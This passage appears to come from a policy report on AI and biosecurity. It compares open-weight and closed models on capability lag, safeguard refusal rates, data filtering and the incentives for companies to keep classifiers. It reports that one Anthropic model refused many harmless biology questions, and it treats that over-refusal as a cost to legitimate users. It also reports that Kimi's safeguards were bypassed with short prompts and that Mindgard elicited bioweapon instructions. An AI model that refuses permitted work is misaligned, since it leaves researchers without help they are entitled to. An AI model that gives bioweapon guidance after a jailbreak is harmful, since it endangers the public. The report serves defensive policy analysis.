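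The choice of test explains part of the spread. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the results DeepSeek chose to publish and eight months behind on CAISI's. The lag has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had fallen from the 6–10 months seen in most of 2025 and has stayed about the same since July.

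Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the lag for biology alone. CAISI's science results suggest it may be shorter than the average. On a set of physics, chemistry and biology problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. On one of the software tests, DeepSeek scored 44 percent, while Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. When Constantinides and Quick gave several models a laboratory question, the best open-weight models did at least as well as Claude Opus 5, which also suggests a shorter lag. But written questions are a poor measure of practical help, and NTI expects a shortage of biological data to widen the gap between open and proprietary models.

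### Outside tests of their safeguards

BioTIER provides the broadest outside evidence on these models' biological safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1 percent of the dangerous requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models. GLM 5.2, from Zhipu AI, refused 33.4 percent, and Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused less than 30 percent. Some smaller closed models did no better than GPT-oss. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, refused 41.1 percent. All these scores are for unaltered models, and an open-weight model would refuse even fewer requests if a user had modified it to stop refusing.

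CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro did not cover biological safeguards, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerned hacking. These government testers could extend their work to biology without anyone's permission. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud computers, whereas it needs OpenAI's cooperation to access a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers. The results would also stay valid for as long as people used the same copy of the model. But the testers could not get a weakness fixed in copies that people had already downloaded.

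Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses nearly all direct requests for help with an attack, but Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found its safeguards easy to defeat. In July, the security firm Mindgard had got two earlier Kimi models to explain how to make biological weapons, according to *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, a BBC report by Vallance (2026). The report doesn't establish whether the instructions would have worked. Moonshot responded reasonably, opening an internal review and saying it welcomed outside input. The review could improve Moonshot's own service and its later models.

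### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese developers have a commercial reason to give their models away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that releasing Kimi K3's weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's computers and help it compete with American companies that keep theirs private. Moonshot would therefore give up much more than Anthropic by promising to withhold weights, since Anthropic does not release its weights anyway.

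In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed a set of safety commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their safety work. The commitments resemble the 2023 White House pledge and share its weakness of setting no minimum standard for biological safeguards.

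The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is closer to a Western safety policy. It covers biological risk and uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that developers should not accept. When the laboratory applied the framework to recent models, it found that none crossed a red line but could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Chinese companies could adopt the framework, but it does not bind them. The Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is also guidance, lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons among the risks of AI.

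Moonshot has shown that an open-weight developer can limit a dangerous ability before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Moonshot gave up some performance that customers might have wanted. Doing the same for biology would be more useful than refusal training alone, if users could not easily restore the lost ability.

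### Filtered data and specialised biological models

Developers can filter a model's training data so that it never learns the most dangerous biology. This suits open-weight models because the protection doesn't depend on refusals that a user can remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models on filtered text and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted far more retraining than models with earlier protections. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody included it with the question, and they were far smaller than Kimi K3. Filtering also makes trusted access harder, since a developer can't simply restore the missing knowledge for a vetted vaccine researcher.

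Filtering has proved less robust in specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filtering slows misuse without blocking it, citing demonstrations by two research teams. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* likewise argues for several layers of protection. Filtering may work better for text than for sequences, but the experiments on language models and biological models differ too much to be sure.

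A survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards on only 3 percent. Many of the tools' makers are academics, who gain recognition when other scientists use their work. This may tempt them to leave safeguards off, whereas a company might do so to avoid losing customers. Funders and journals could require a risk assessment before funding or publishing their work, much as the US government uses research grants to promote DNA screening.

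In March 2024, more than 90 scientists signed a voluntary pledge on the responsible use of AI in protein design. They promised to assess the risks of their systems and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. An outsider could check the DNA promise against a laboratory's purchases. The promise to assess risks is much vaguer, and the pledge does not set a level of danger at which a scientist must keep a model private.

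These tools have been hard for novices to use. RAND notes that the need for expertise is a barrier to misuse, but that AI agents may erode it. RAND therefore tested whether seven agents could choose suitable tools for a biological task, and studied how the agents handled two of those tools. If agents can operate the tools, a general-purpose model with strong safeguards could still stop a novice from using a dangerous specialised model, but an open-weight agent without safeguards would remove that protection.

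Restricting access to the tools would help, but perhaps only temporarily. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of safeguards against AI-enabled biological weapons, wants tiered access to the most easily misused data, so that legitimate scientists can still use it (Owens 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). NTI describes companies that offer biological design through a website while keeping the model and data private. However, limited access can also make it harder for outsiders to learn what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose models may increasingly be able to recreate some functions of restricted tools from public papers and software. This concern is realistic, because GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt published tools in SecureBio's tests.

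### Whether safeguards at leading companies buy useful time

SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. The best argument for keeping the safeguards is that they give governments and laboratories time to prepare. If permissive models reach a dangerous ability six months after the closed ones, that time is six months. UK AISI describes the lag as advance notice.

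The new US policy on DNA screening, which comes into full force in October 2027, shows how much that time might matter. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in December 2026 that better screening would make much harder to use. Without safeguards on the closed model, the ability would be available for about ten months before the policy was fully in force. If safeguards held until an open-weight model caught up, that period would fall to seven months with a three-month lag, or two months with an eight-month lag.

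This lead time is useful only if somebody notices the new ability and warns the people who can respond. Panjabi complains that nobody had agreed on a response when AI crossed a biological threshold in 2026, which suggests that much of the lead time may be wasted. Raschka's figures count only from public releases, and companies may have had private models with the same ability earlier. A company could therefore lengthen the lead time by sharing what it learns before release.

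A delay of a few months before an ability reaches permissive models also helps only where defences can be improved in that time. Suppliers can update screening software and health agencies can rehearse a response, but nobody can build a national monitoring system for new diseases so quickly. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a programme that covers detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding to them and making society more resilient. Much of it would take years, and successive delays don't add up to more time for long projects. If every ability reaches permissive models three months late, a two-year project still has to start long before anyone sees the danger it is meant to address.

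Finally, a widely shared jailbreak or the theft of a closed model would end the delay early. UK AISI reliably finds universal jailbreaks, so the real delay is probably somewhat shorter than the lag between models.

Safeguards can still help after an open-weight model has caught up with the safeguarded ones. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so most people would have to use the model through a company that runs it for them. That company could check requests if it chose to. Many people also stay with the product they know, which is partly why Anthropic could spot its five worrying cases.

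The sooner open-weight models catch up, the more a company pays for each month of protection. In a hypothetical example, a classifier costs $30 million to build and $10 million a month in false refusals, and the company switches it off as soon as an equally capable open-weight model appears. If that takes six months, the company pays $90 million in all, or $15 million for each month of protection. If it takes three months, the company pays $20 million a month, and if it takes one month, it pays $40 million.

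Customers also get a better alternative as the lag shrinks. In the assurance version of the two-company example, when the rival keeps its safeguards, company A earns 10 by keeping its own and 9 by dropping them. When the rival has none, A earns 7 by keeping them and 8 by dropping them. If the rival is instead an open-weight model that never has safeguards but is good enough for only a share x of A's business, A faces the second pair of payoffs on that share and the first pair on the rest. It then earns 10 − 3x by keeping its safeguards and 9 − x by dropping them, so keeping them is more profitable only while x is below one half. Past that point, assurances from the other leading companies would not help, because the open-weight model alone makes dropping safeguards more profitable.

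Companies can raise that limit by mistakenly refusing fewer harmless questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the benchmark's harmless questions in October, and about 57 percent in early November. Many of these questions were close to dangerous subjects. A biologist whose harmless question goes unanswered has a good reason to try Kimi, and a more accurate classifier would remove that reason without helping an attacker. Law can also keep safeguards in place when they are no longer in a company's commercial interest, whereas OpenAI's clause on competitors could let the company relax its safeguards.
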